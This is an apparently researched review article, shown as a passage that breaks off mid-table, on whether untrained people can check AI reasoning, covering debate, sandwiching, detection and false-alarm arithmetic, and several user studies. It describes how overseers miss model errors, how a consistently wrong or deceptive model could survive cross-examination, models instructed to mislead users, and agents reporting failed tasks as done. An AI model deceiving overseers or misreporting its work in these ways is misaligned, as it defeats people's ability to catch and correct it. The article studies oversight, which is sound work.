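# Can untrained members of the public usefully oversee AI reasoning?

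## What would make oversight by untrained people useful, and how is it measured?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means checking what an AI system says or does so that people can catch and correct errors and harmful behaviour. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk systems. Most writing on oversight focuses on professionals. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue that organisations must designate and train their overseers, using the example of a senior radiologist who audits software that reads head scans. Yet much of the human judgment that goes into AI comes from people with far less training, such as online workers paid to rate a model's answers, or ordinary users deciding whether to believe what they read. A layperson, in the strict sense, has neither expertise in the subject at issue nor training in evaluating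 AI.

The AI systems here are mostly language models, programs that learn from large collections of text and then answer questions or carry out tasks by producing more text. Many write out a chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that comes before or with an answer. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) points out that a chain of thought need not describe how the model actually reached its answer. Someone who reads it to check the answer can therefore at best check whether the argument holds up.

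Even that is now often beyond most people, and sometimes beyond everyone. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the prime numbers, which he had found with the company's model Claude. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that there was no paper to read, only 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The computer checks succeeded, but *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) calls the text basically incomprehensible. A machine can take over the checking in formal mathematics, but AI proofs in ordinary prose still need human reviewers. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* describes subtly wrong arguments that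 may soon overwhelm the available reviewers, and Physics World reports that too few people have the skills to check such proofs. Medical and legal advice also has no equivalent of Lean.

Human opinion still shapes these systems. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or rank a model's outputs, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they rate highly. Developers also use human ratings to compare finished models. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) warn in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that RLHF will produce models that merely sound truthful if the raters cannot tell true answers from false ones. Researchers in scalable oversight try to solve this problem by studying how judges, human or machine, can supervise AI systems more capable than they are.

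### Who the untrained people are, and what they do

Experimenters often call their participants "non-experts", which can mean that they lack knowledge of the subject, such as contract law, or that they lack practice in evaluating. Practiced evaluators know which faults to look for, how to apply a rating scale, and which biases can affect their judgment. Knowing a subject does not by itself give someone these skills. *Methodological reflections for AI alignment research using human feedback* (2023) recommends that even handpicked subject experts receive instruction about biases and training in the rating criteria.

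People can have relevant training without subject knowledge. The judges in Michael and colleagues' experiment had never read the stories they had to answer questions about, but of the 19 people who took part, 12 were undergraduates on New York University's debate team and six belonged to the research team. Good results from such a group are much stronger evidence about people who lack the facts than about the public. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) came closer to the public by recruiting 800 workers from Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks and asking each to read one piece of AI reasoning.

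Laypeople in this research do one of four jobs. Some question a model, chatting with it until they are ready to commit to an answer. Some act as judges, reading one or more arguments and deciding what to believe. Others check facts, rating claims as true or false, usually in groups large enough for researchers to pool their ratings. And some do red teaming, deliberately trying to make a system behave badly to find its faults. Red teaming needs its own measure, the number of real faults found, because a developer can usually replay a reported attack to see whether it works, so a mistaken report does little harm.

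Judging has two standard formats. In a debate, two AIs (or two people standing in for them) argue for opposing answers and the judge picks one. Researchers hope that lies are harder to defend than to expose. In a consultancy, one adviser argues for one answer, and the experimenters usually assign it the wrong answer half the time. Some studies instead use open consultancy, where the adviser argues for whichever answer it favours. This is much closer to how people use a chatbot.

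### Where the right answer comes from

To score a participant's verdict, the experimenter has to know the correct answer, and the participant must not. The easiest way to arrange this is to use questions that already have an answer key. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) uses questions from MMLU, a collection largely from practice tests for school, university and professional exams, and from QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words.

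A long story also lets experimenters limit what the judge knows. Bowman and colleagues allowed five minutes, too little to read the whole story. Michael and colleagues created an information gap between the debaters and the judge. The debaters could read the whole story, but the judge saw only the short quotations they chose to reveal. General knowledge helped little because the stories were fiction. In 91% of debates, the judge initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%.

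Another method is to introduce errors into sound reasoning. Park and colleagues had a model write clean chains of thought about moral scenarios, then produced altered versions that left out a needed step, contradicted an earlier one, or invented a detail found in neither the picture nor the text. Two annotators confirmed the intended error in 95.8% of cases. The experimenter therefore knows which error reviewers should find, even when the moral verdict is open to dispute. The drawback is that these deliberate errors may be easier or harder to spot than the ones a model makes unprompted.

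The most ambitious design is called sandwiching. Ajeya Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, proposed choosing a task at which a model is more capable than one group of people but less capable than another, then looking for ways to help the less capable group reproduce the more capable group's judgments. Her running example was whether people with no clinician among them could get sound medical advice from a model trained on large amounts of both medical research and nonsense.

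In the procedure Bowman and colleagues describe, non-experts work with the model, using the technique being tested, until they are convinced that it does the task properly. They may not use any help from experts, including anything experts have already written. Experts join only at the end, when they compare the result with what the model achieves under their own careful supervision. This exposes mistakes that the non-experts could not have discovered. The researchers then revise the technique and repeat the cycle. They aim for a technique reliable enough to work without experts, because there will be no experts for a model that surpasses everyone.

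In practice, researchers relax the design. Bowman and colleagues used answer keys in place of experts, and their participants could talk to the model but not retrain it. They also excluded one of the five participants on each task from the results, because that person did better unaided than the model did and the design requires the model to outperform unaided participants. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) keeps the expert. Its users, who have limited experience of software development, steer a model that drafts the requirements for a program, and an expert who took no part then judges the outcome.

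One reader of Cotra's post objected that the problem is centuries old. A business owner knows what she wants from a contract and a lawyer knows the law, but the reader expected that an owner who was also a legal expert would still get a better contract than the two of them together. This is a good reason not to expect quick success, but it doesn't count against using sandwiching as a measurement, because the gap between the pair and the expert owner is what sandwiching measures.

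### The yardsticks

Judges' accuracy should be compared with three baselines. The lowest is chance, which is 50% on yes-or-no questions. The second is unaided accuracy, measured before participants have any contact with the model, which shows how much the model's help adds. The third, and the easiest to forget, is the deference baseline, the accuracy a judge would reach by always accepting the model's answer. In an experiment reported in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), 192 people recruited online scored 55% unaided and 71% after chatting with a model. The model alone scored 75%, so they would have done better by accepting all its answers.

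The accuracy people get by always agreeing with the AI consultant depends on the format. When a coin toss decides which answer the consultant defends, always agreeing yields 50%, and people with a little discernment do better. In an open consultancy, where the model chooses which answer to defend, always agreeing with a model that is right 75% of the time yields 75%. A new procedure can therefore beat the usual coin-toss consultancy and still leave people less accurate than if they had always agreed with the model.

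Overall accuracy also combines two rates that are better measured separately. The detection rate, *d*, is the share of flawed outputs that a judge flags as flawed. The false alarm rate, *f*, is the share of sound outputs that the judge flags as flawed. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) treats oversight as a signal detection problem. Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate how well someone can tell two things apart from how readily that person raises the alarm. A judge who flags everything has a detection rate of 100%, but also a false alarm rate of 100%. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), in which the overseers are language models, describes one that rejects 99% of wrong recommendations and also 58% of correct ones.

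Another measure is calibration, or how well a judge's confidence matches their accuracy. When a well-calibrated judge is 80% sure, the judge is right about 80% of the time. Researchers use scoring rules to encourage judges to report their confidence honestly. Michael and colleagues scored each judge by the base-2 logarithm of the probability placed on the correct answer, minus 0.05 for every extra round of argument the judge requested. Before that deduction, a judge who stays at 50% scores −1, one who puts 90% on the right answer scores about −0.15, and one who puts 99% on the wrong answer scores about −6.6.

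People can be well calibrated without overseeing the model at all. Someone who says "75%" to every answer from a model that is right 75% of the time is perfectly calibrated but hasn't caught any errors. Something like this seems to have happened in Recchia and colleagues' experiment. The group that deferred more to the model got better Brier scores (a measure based on the squared gap between stated probability and outcome), which the researchers attributed partly to the model usually being right.

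### When overruling the model helps

Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions and is right with probability *a*. A layperson reads each answer and flags the ones that look wrong, and every flag reverses the answer. The final answer is right if the model was right and the layperson left it alone, which has probability *a*(1 − *f*), or if the model was wrong and the layperson flagged it, which has probability (1 − *a*)*d*. Accuracy after overruling is the sum:

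*a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*d*

Overruling helps only if this exceeds *a*. Subtracting *a* from both sides leaves (1 − *a*)*d* > *af*, meaning that the errors put right must outnumber the right answers spoiled. Solving for *a* gives the condition:

*a* < *d* / (*d* + *f*)

Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, and a layperson catches 70% of its errors and raises false alarms on 15% of its right answers. The layperson's rates are realistic for a reader of AI reasoning. Park and colleagues' participants flagged 69.0% of chains containing a contradiction, 66.3% of those with an invented detail and 15.5% of the clean ones. The match is loose because they were looking for faulty reasoning, which can accompany a right answer. The limit here is 0.70/0.85, or about 82%, and the model's 90% accuracy is already above it. Over 1,000 answers, the counts are as follows.

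| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right | 135 | 765 | 900 |
| Model wrong | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Total | 205 | 795 | 1,000 |

Reversing the 205 flagged answers corrects 70 wrong answers but makes 135 right ones wrong. Accuracy falls from 90% to 83.5%, even though this layperson can tell good answers from bad to some degree.

Reversing flagged answers improves accuracy only when more than half of them are wrong, and here about 34% are. That threshold is harder to reach when the model is more accurate. A layperson who catches 70% of errors needs a false alarm rate below 7.8% to improve on a model that is right 90% of the time, and below about 0.7% to improve on one that is right 99% of the time. Improvement is harder still on questions with more than two possible answers, because a correct flag doesn't show which of the other answers is right.

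Subject expertise does not guarantee more useful oversight. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checking an AI's assessments of teaching videos caught 44% of planted errors with a 10% false alarm rate. If each of their flags had reversed a yes-or-no answer, the flags would have improved accuracy only if the AI was right less than about 81% of the time, which is close to the limit for the layperson in the example.

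The formula also treats *d* and *f* as fixed, which they probably are not. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) tested whether people could tell when face-recognition software had wrongly matched two different faces. Even untrained reviewers could. But the reviewers' detection rate dropped by more than half at the software's strictest setting, which falsely matches one in 100,000 pairs of different people. Presumably the false matches that remain at a strict setting involve faces that really do look alike. If language models' errors follow the same pattern, a better model makes fewer errors but they are harder to detect, so *d* falls as *a* rises.

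### Other uses for the same flags

Reversing a flagged answer is about the crudest way to use a flag. Gaube and colleagues' list of interventions also includes halting a process, escalating a decision and retraining the system. Suppose the 205 flagged answers go to an expert. About 34% of them are wrong, against 10% of all answers, so the expert finds 70 errors, where 205 random answers would contain about 20. If the expert corrects all 70 and introduces no new ones, accuracy rises to 97%, compared with 83.5% when the same answers are reversed. The usefulness of lay oversight therefore depends at least as much on what people do with the judgment as on how good it is.

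*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) gives a real example of such sorting, though a simple program does the flagging. The program looks for tasks that an AI agent reported as done but had failed. Flagging the most suspicious 10% of cases catches 72% of these failures, but half of the flags are false alarms, so reversing the agent's report in every flagged case would introduce as many errors as it corrected. The flags are valuable for choosing which cases human reviewers read, and the paper recommends them only for that.

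Another option is to block each flagged answer until someone has looked at it. In the example, this holds up 135 sound answers to stop 70 wrong ones, which is worthwhile if letting an error through is at least about twice as bad as delaying a sound answer. That is easily true for an answer about a drug dose, but not for one in a pub quiz. Adding more checks does not remove the trade-off. Zhang and colleagues analyse a procedure that rejects a claim if it fails any one of a series of checks. Each added check guards against false claims but also gives a true claim one more chance to fail. If every check wrongly fails a true claim 5% of the time, five independent checks will reject about 23% of true claims.

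A layperson can give a judgment without reacting to the model's answer. Usually the person accepts or rejects the model's advice, but *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports gains in accuracy from collecting the human and AI judgments independently and then combining them.

Lay judgment perhaps has its widest effect in training. RLHF trains a model to produce responses that people rate highly. Raters' random errors largely average out over many ratings, but the errors they share do not. Park and colleagues' participants flagged only 39.4% of the reasoning chains that left out a needed step, well below their rate for contradictions. Ratings from people like these would penalise a model less for omitting an awkward step than for contradicting itself, so training on them would probably leave more of the omissions in place.

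## Can laypeople get correct answers by questioning a model?

The most direct way to check a model's answer is to question the model. Someone who doubts an answer can ask the model for its reasons, rephrase the question, or open a new chat and see whether the answer changes. This needs no special software or second model, so it is a natural baseline for more elaborate oversight methods.

The early evidence was encouraging. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues had people answer four-option questions while talking to a chat assistant built by Anthropic. Some were exam questions from MMLU, and others were QuALITY questions about a story the participants had no time to read. Participants using the assistant did better than either the participants or the assistant alone.

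| | Exam questions (MMLU) | Timed story questions (QuALITY) |
|---|---|---|
| Participant alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57% | 59% |
| Model alone, best prompting | 66% | 67% |
| Participant with model | 75% | 77% |

The best prompting method had the model write 20 chains of thought and kept the one that a separate scoring model rated highest. Participants still beat the resulting deference baseline by about ten percentage points.

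The participants' notes show that they came to trust the model on facts but not on arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. They asked about each option separately, as a true-or-false question, and reset the chat in between because the model tended not to contradict what it had already written. For questions about the stories, they asked the model for a quotation and then searched the text for it. One exam question asked for the legal name of a deed restriction that allowed only houses on lots of at least two acres. The model first called it a restrictive covenant, which was not among the options. The participant reset the chat, had the model define the options, and asked which definition fitted a limit on lot size. After another reset, the participant asked the whole question at once. Both approaches gave the correct answer, "negative covenant".

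Bowman and colleagues hired these participants through Surge AI, a data-labelling company that selected and trained them, so they were not quite members of the public. The results also come from only eight people. The interface revealed the correct answer after every question, so participants could learn which tactics worked, but this seems to have helped little. Their accuracy rose by less than one point on average between the first half of the work and the second. They also became overconfident. When the confidence of their pooled vote on an exam question was 99%, the vote was right 81% of the time.

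### Knowing some answers and deferring on the rest

Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed Bowman's transcripts to see whether the questioning itself had helped. On the exam questions, participants sent more messages when they answered incorrectly (5.6 on average) than when they answered correctly (4.5). In a second set of data from the same laboratory, the averages were 5.8 and 3.6. People who reset the chat at least once also did worse than people who never reset it.

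Recchia and colleagues suggest a simpler strategy that would produce such results: answer the question yourself if you know the answer, and otherwise accept what the model says. Some rough arithmetic shows how far this could go. Suppose a participant knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses among the four options on the rest. An unaided accuracy of 57.2% then means that

*k* + (1 − *k*)/4 = 0.572

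which makes *k* about 43%. If this participant accepts the model's direct answer to the other 57% of questions, and the model is right on 57.2% of those, the combined accuracy is 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572, or about 76%. Bowman and colleagues measured 75.4%.

The match is partly luck, because the calculation assumes that people always recognize when they know an answer, and that the model does as well on the questions that stump them as on the others, although some questions are probably hard for everyone. But it does mean that people could get the result on exam questions without any skill at telling the model's good answers from its bad ones. The correlation with conversation length is weaker evidence, because people presumably ask more about harder questions, and would get more of those wrong even if every message helped.

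For the story questions, by contrast, the same calculation gives 72%, below the 77% that participants reached, and Recchia and colleagues found no relation between conversation length and success. A likely reason is that participants had the story on screen. They could not read all of it in five minutes, but they could check whether a quotation was real and read the text around it. Someone asking about contract law had no comparable text to check against.

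If the gain on exam questions came mostly from people's own knowledge, it should shrink as models learn more, because there will be fewer questions that a typical person can answer and the model cannot.

### Questions that participants could not answer themselves

Recchia and colleagues designed their first study to remove the influence of prior knowledge. The 192 participants came from Prolific, a website that pays members of the public to take part in research. Each answered four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine, and Lojban, a constructed language that very few people have learned. The researchers did not screen out lawyers or doctors, but an unaided accuracy of 55% suggests that few participants had much relevant knowledge.

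Participants could question GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from early 2023. The researchers had already asked the model every question directly and recorded its answers. They gave each participant four questions, exactly three of which the model had answered correctly. Participants knew only that the model was right most of the time. A tutorial taught them the tactics that Bowman's participants had found useful. They then spent about seven minutes on each question.

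The participants finished at 71% accuracy, below the model's own 75%. The probability they placed on the model's direct answer typically rose from about 53% to about 81%, but they moved only about half as far towards a wrong answer as towards a right one (measured in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability for an answer divided by the probability against it). So they could partly tell right answers from wrong ones, but not well enough to improve on accepting the answers of a model this accurate.

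The detection and false alarm rates show why. Each of the 192 participants faced one question on which the model's direct answer was wrong, and 72 of them ended up with the right answer, a detection rate of 38%. Since overall accuracy was 71%, participants must also have missed the right answer in about 100 of the 576 cases where the model's direct answer was correct, a false alarm rate of roughly 18%. By the break-even formula given earlier, judgments like these improve on a model only if it is right less than about 68% of the time.

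Half the participants began by reading two arguments written by a model, one for each option. In a full debate, each side would also have answered the other. Their final accuracy was 73%, against 69% for those who had not seen the arguments, but the difference was not statistically significant in the planned test. The effect was clearer in an unplanned comparison of the questions the model got wrong, on which people who had read both arguments were more accurate. They also moved less towards the model's answer in general. Only the group without the arguments scored clearly below the model's 75%, so reading the case for both sides may at least keep people from doing worse than if they had simply accepted the model's answers.

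Some participants knew they could earn a £6 bonus if their way of questioning the model proved useful, but they did no better than the rest.

### What cross-examination caught

Recchia and colleagues read all 72 conversations in which a participant ended up right although the model's direct answer had been wrong.

| What happened | Conversations |
|---|---|
| The participant drew out contradictions, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both | 40 |
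| The model argued for the correct answer this time, without openly contradicting itself later | 20 |
| The participant got no useful information | 6 |
| The participant seems to have entered the opposite of the intended answer | 4 |
| The participant consulted an outside source, against the rules | 1 |
| The participant already knew the answer | 1 |

Only the first row is clearly evidence of successful oversight. It covers 21% of the 192 cases in which the model had been wrong.

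The technique behind many of those 40 successes resembles a barrister's cross-examination. A participant asks for an answer and an explanation, then resets the chat so that the model can't use its earlier replies to stay consistent. The participant then asks about one fact that the explanation relied on, without mentioning the explanation. If the model's new answer contradicts what it said before, at least one of the two statements is false. Laypeople can recognize this without knowing any law or medicine, because they only have to judge whether the two statements are consistent.

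It works less well than that description suggests. When there are only two options, a participant who doubts one can pick the other. On an open question, a contradiction would only show that something was wrong. Inconsistency is also weak evidence of error in a model that changes its answers from chat to chat, as GPT-3.5 did in the 20 conversations in the second row. A participant who questions such a model for long enough will find contradictions around its correct answers too. Participants failed to accept about a hundred correct answers, some perhaps for this reason, but Recchia and colleagues examined only the successes, so nobody knows how many.

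More fundamentally, cross-examination cannot expose a model that is consistently wrong. Recchia and colleagues expect it to fail against a model that has a coherent set of false beliefs or deceives competently. In Bowman's deed question, for example, if the model had learned a false definition of "negative covenant", it would probably have repeated it after every reset, and the participant's careful procedure would have confirmed the error.

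Recchia and colleagues also tested whether any participant had found a reusable questioning strategy. They gave GPT-3.5 one transcript from each participant, told it to imitate the human's approach, and had it answer new questions on which it normally scored 75%. No transcript raised its accuracy by the target of ten points. The best raised it to 84.9% and came from a participant who had unusually long conversations with the model. The researchers think the length itself improved accuracy by getting the model to reconsider its first answer. Newer models that write out a chain of thought before answering already do much of this without human prompting.

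### Looking things up

An obvious remedy is to let people check the model's answer against other sources. For their second study, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom through Upwork, an online job marketplace, choosing people who had shown commitment in a short trial version. They were well educated, and not all were strictly laypeople. Of the 116 people in the study, including a small comparison group, 16 had worked or trained in medicine and 10 in law. The researchers found no sign that this experience affected the results.

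Each freelancer worked through 48 two-option questions on law, surgery and Lojban over several weeks. They first gave their own probability for each option. Then they read GPT-4's answer and its argument, knowing that such answers were right most of the time (the actual rate was again 75%), and gave a new probability. After searching the web for about 20 minutes, with AI tools forbidden, they gave a final probability. Half of the freelancers also had a list of questions worth researching, which GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer.

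Freelancers with no guidance finished at 74% and those with guidance at 73%. If they had all accepted the model's answer every time, they would have scored 75%.

The web searches did make people more confident in the model's answer, whether it was right or wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes. They suggest that people became surer of the conclusion whenever they found support for any claim in the argument.

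One of the Lojban questions shows how easily that can happen. The task was to choose the better of two Lojban translations of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The candidates differed in only one word, *klaku* or *krixa*. The model's argument went through the whole sentence, and its guidance included checking the opening words, which mean "At the funeral, I". Someone who looks these up and finds that the model translated them correctly may well trust it more, even though they appear in both candidates and so can't show which is right. Most arguments for a wrong answer contain many true statements like this, and they are usually the easiest to verify.

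The guidance may have made this worse. Subject experts judged that only about 40% of the suggested questions were likely to help a non-expert's research. In the first wave of the study, people with guidance scored slightly lower than people without it (72% against 74%). In the second wave, which paid a $15 bonus for each correct answer on most of the questions, the groups did equally well. Over both waves, the guidance made people less willing to accept the model's right answers without making them less drawn to its wrong ones.

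Ten more people answered the same questions using web search alone, without seeing the model's answer. They averaged 73%, the same as the people who had the model's help, but their individual scores varied much more. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people in the main study, while two others scored 50% and 58%. Reading the model's answer first seems to have pulled nearly everyone towards the model's accuracy, which helps people who are weaker at research and holds back those who are stronger. The group was small and not randomly assigned, so this result is only suggestive, but it fits the earlier finding that human and AI judgments can be more accurate when they are collected separately and then combined.

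### Trusting a model with a good record

In both of Recchia's studies, participants knew from the start that the model was usually right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) instead let participants find out how often the model was right. In the first experiment, 123 psychology undergraduates each discussed five questions on science, logic or probability with a newer model, GPT-4.5. The researchers had told the model which answer to defend. Depending on the student, it defended the correct answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. After each of these conversations, the student learned the correct answer.

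In the fifth conversation, the model always disagreed with the student. When it argued for a false answer, 96% of students accepted that answer if the model had been right in all four earlier conversations, and 61% did if it had been wrong in all four. The researchers had picked a final question that the student was unsure about, and they estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance. The 61% is therefore less alarming than it looks, though it still suggests a lot of trust in a model that had been wrong every time.

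When Jones and colleagues withheld the correct answers, people did not learn even this much. An adviser that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, and one that was always right persuaded them 38% of the time. Even after four conversations with the model that was always wrong, people had not recognized that it was unreliable. This casts some doubt on Bowman's result, because participants in that study saw the correct answer after every question, and people overseeing a model that knows more than they do would not have that feedback.

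The students who had feedback noticed that the bad adviser was often wrong, but could not tell why. On a seven-point scale, they rated the idea that it had made mistakes (5.7) almost as highly as the correct explanation, that someone had instructed it to mislead them (5.9). Someone overseeing AI would want to know the difference, because they should correct a model that makes mistakes but stop using one that misleads on purpose.

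Some of this deference is sensible, because someone who just wants the answer is usually right to trust an adviser with a perfect record. But deferring makes that person useless as an overseer, and the better the model's record, the stronger the reason to defer.

### When the user holds the facts

Unlike the questions discussed so far, a patient's question does not come with everything the model needs to answer it, because only the patient knows the symptoms. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, Nature Medicine, 2026) tested this situation with 1,298 people, recruited through Prolific to match the make-up of the UK's adult population.

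Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a 20-year-old student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. They agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Each participant read a scenario, imagined being the patient, chose a course of action, and named the conditions that led them to choose it. Some could consult one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge.

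Given the full text of a scenario, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. Participants who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the control group had 1.76 times higher odds of naming a relevant condition than they did. The models alone identified the right course of action 56.3% of the time, while participants using them did so less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group.

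Part of this loss occurred before participants had any advice to judge. In conversations with participants, the models mentioned a relevant condition 66% to 73% of the time, about 25 percentage points less often than when they were given the whole scenario. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that the user's first message left out important details in 16. In seven of those, the user added more later, sometimes in response to a question from the model. The models also made mistakes. One response focused on the words "Saudi Arabia", which were incidental to the case. Two users described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar terms, but one was told to lie down in a dark room, while the other was correctly told to seek emergency care.

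The rest of the loss, more than 30 points, occurred when a relevant condition appeared in the chat but the user left it out of the final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions in users' final lists, 38.7% were correct. Someone choosing at random from the model's suggestions would have done almost as well, so these users could barely tell good suggestions from bad ones. One user explained a choice by writing that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

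This measure is a little too strict, because a person who goes to hospital after a chatbot's warning has been well served even if they don't remember the name of the disease. The choice of action matters more, and the gap there was much smaller. Even so, the models' advice produced no measurable improvement over a search engine.

Failing to supply information and failing to spot bad advice need different remedies. A user with excellent judgment can still get bad advice after leaving out an important symptom, and checking the model's reasoning won't reveal the omission if the reasoning is sound given what the user supplied. Recchia's participants faced the second problem, since the model had the whole question and they only had to judge its answer.

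### Getting the model to ask

Follow-up questions from the model could draw out details that users omit. Bean's models dated from 2024. In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) looked at how newer models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic respond to a vague first message. They wrote four cases that seem harmless at first but turn out to be serious. In one, the patient first mentions vomiting and possible food poisoning, and only later reveals diabetes and a skipped insulin injection, which together suggest a life-threatening complication.

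In 9 of 12 trials (four cases with each of three models), the first reply gave self-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. The exception was the case that opened with chest pain, where all three models asked questions from the start, so they can do this when the message sounds alarming. None of the models began the vomiting case by asking about long-term illness or medication. A short general instruction to ask first and advise later reduced the number of trials with early advice from 9 to 0, but even then only one model asked the vomiting patient about illness or medication at the start.

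Hua and colleagues used scripted and simulated patients, so their result is limited evidence about real ones. Bean and colleagues had earlier tried replacing their participants with a language model, and these simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than real people did. The simulated patients' success on a given scenario also did not predict how well real people would do on it.

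Users can also become less watchful when the assistant asks them questions. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people from Prolific, most of them regular AI users, plan everyday matters with an assistant, such as renting a flat or buying a smart lock. The assistant asked half of them two questions about their preferences before it answered. Everyone received one sound plan and two that each broke a stated requirement. The people who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. They also spent less time checking the plans and accepted more of them unchanged, including the faulty ones.

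People were particularly likely to miss a fault in a part of the plan that the assistant had asked about. In the smart-lock task, the assistant could ask whether the user wanted to install the lock personally or have someone else do it. A plan can match that preference and still fail to meet the requirement that the lock be installed within a week. Zheng and colleagues suggest that being asked makes people feel understood, which lowers their guard. After a question about one detail, people apparently feel that the assistant has dealt with the whole subject.

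Anyone could have found the faults by comparing the plan with the list of requirements. Of the 180 people, 143 said they always or often compare options and check details when they use AI. Yet in a pilot with 21 people, only six noticed a broken requirement, and only one noticed a statement that contradicted its attached source.

### Higher scores with better models

Nearly all the evidence on lay questioning comes from models that are now well behind the best. Bowman's evidence dates from 2022 and Recchia's from 2023. Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether newer models would help real users or just widen the gap between what the model can do alone and what people get out of it. Hua and colleagues' work does not replicate Bean and colleagues' experiment, because it had no real users.

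*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) offers some more hopeful evidence from biology. It compared novices who could use language models with novices who had only the internet. Access to the models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, and the novices who had it often came close to the models' own scores or beat them. The tasks came from existing tests, so novices could presumably give the model the entire question. Bean's participants could have done the same with their scenarios but mostly did not. That may explain why the novices with models did much better than those with only the internet, while Bean's participants did not do much better than people with a search engine.

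A higher score of this kind is good for the people using the model, but it does not by itself show that they can oversee it, because novices who copied every answer would also score close to the model. To find out whether novices caught any errors, researchers would have to count how often they correctly answered the questions that the model got wrong, as Recchia and colleagues did with GPT-3.5.

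## Which errors in a model's written reasoning do lay readers notice?

People often read a single answer and the model's reasoning, then decide whether to believe it without asking questions that would let them compare replies. Park and colleagues tested how well people can spot bad reasoning in this situation.

Each of the 800 crowdworkers, all in the United States, saw a picture with a short description of a social situation, a model's reasoning about it, and the model's verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. They said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. Then they rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed with the verdict and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgments.

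Suppose the text says that Tom took his neighbour's bicycle without asking and returned it an hour later. An error-free chain of thought might read: "The bicycle belongs to the neighbour. Tom did not ask to use it. He therefore had no permission, and using other people's property without permission is wrong. So Tom acted wrongly." The table shows how each type of error could change this invented example, alongside the results from the real chains.

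| Version | Change to the example | Flagged as flawed | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Omission | The step about permission is missing | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | A later step says that Tom had permission | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | "Tom wore gloves to avoid leaving fingerprints" | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Some of these flags probably had nothing to do with the planted error, since people also flagged 15.5% of the clean chains. If they flagged the same share of flawed chains for unrelated reasons, only about 28% noticed the omission, compared with 63% for the contradiction and 60% for the invented detail.

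A reader can point to a contradiction or check a detail against the picture, but to notice an omission, they have to work out what the argument needs and see that it is missing. Most people reading about Tom would supply the missing step without thinking. Park and colleagues accept that participants may have considered some of the missing steps too obvious to mention, which would make those omissions fairly harmless. But people can fill a gap just as easily when the missing premise is false. The shortened chain would read just as smoothly if the neighbour had told Tom years ago to help himself to the bicycle.

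Language models have the same weakness. Park and colleagues gave six of them the same task, and they caught 30% to 68% of the omissions but 70% to 94% of the contradictions. The instructions also strongly affected how many omissions a model caught. In another test, a model asked only whether the reasoning contained an error found 31% of the omissions. Given definitions of the three error types, it found 79%, and its false alarm rate stayed at 20%. When told to look for a missing premise, it found 90% but also flagged half of the error-free chains. The researchers did not try these instructions on people, so people's 39% may partly reflect how vague the question was.

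### Agreeing with the verdict

Participants who agreed more with the verdict flagged fewer errors (a correlation of −0.29). Participants answered the question about errors first, so spotting an error may have lowered their agreement. Park and colleagues do not claim that agreement made people less attentive.

Better evidence comes from a part of the experiment that the researchers controlled. For each scenario, they prepared one chain that ended in the verdict favoured by the dataset's human labels and one that ended in the opposite verdict. On clean chains, participants' agreement averaged 5.86 with the favoured verdicts and 2.54 with the opposite ones.

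| Share flagged as flawed | Verdict matches the labels | Verdict contradicts the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4% | 27% |
| Omission | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% |
| Invented detail | 51% | 78% |

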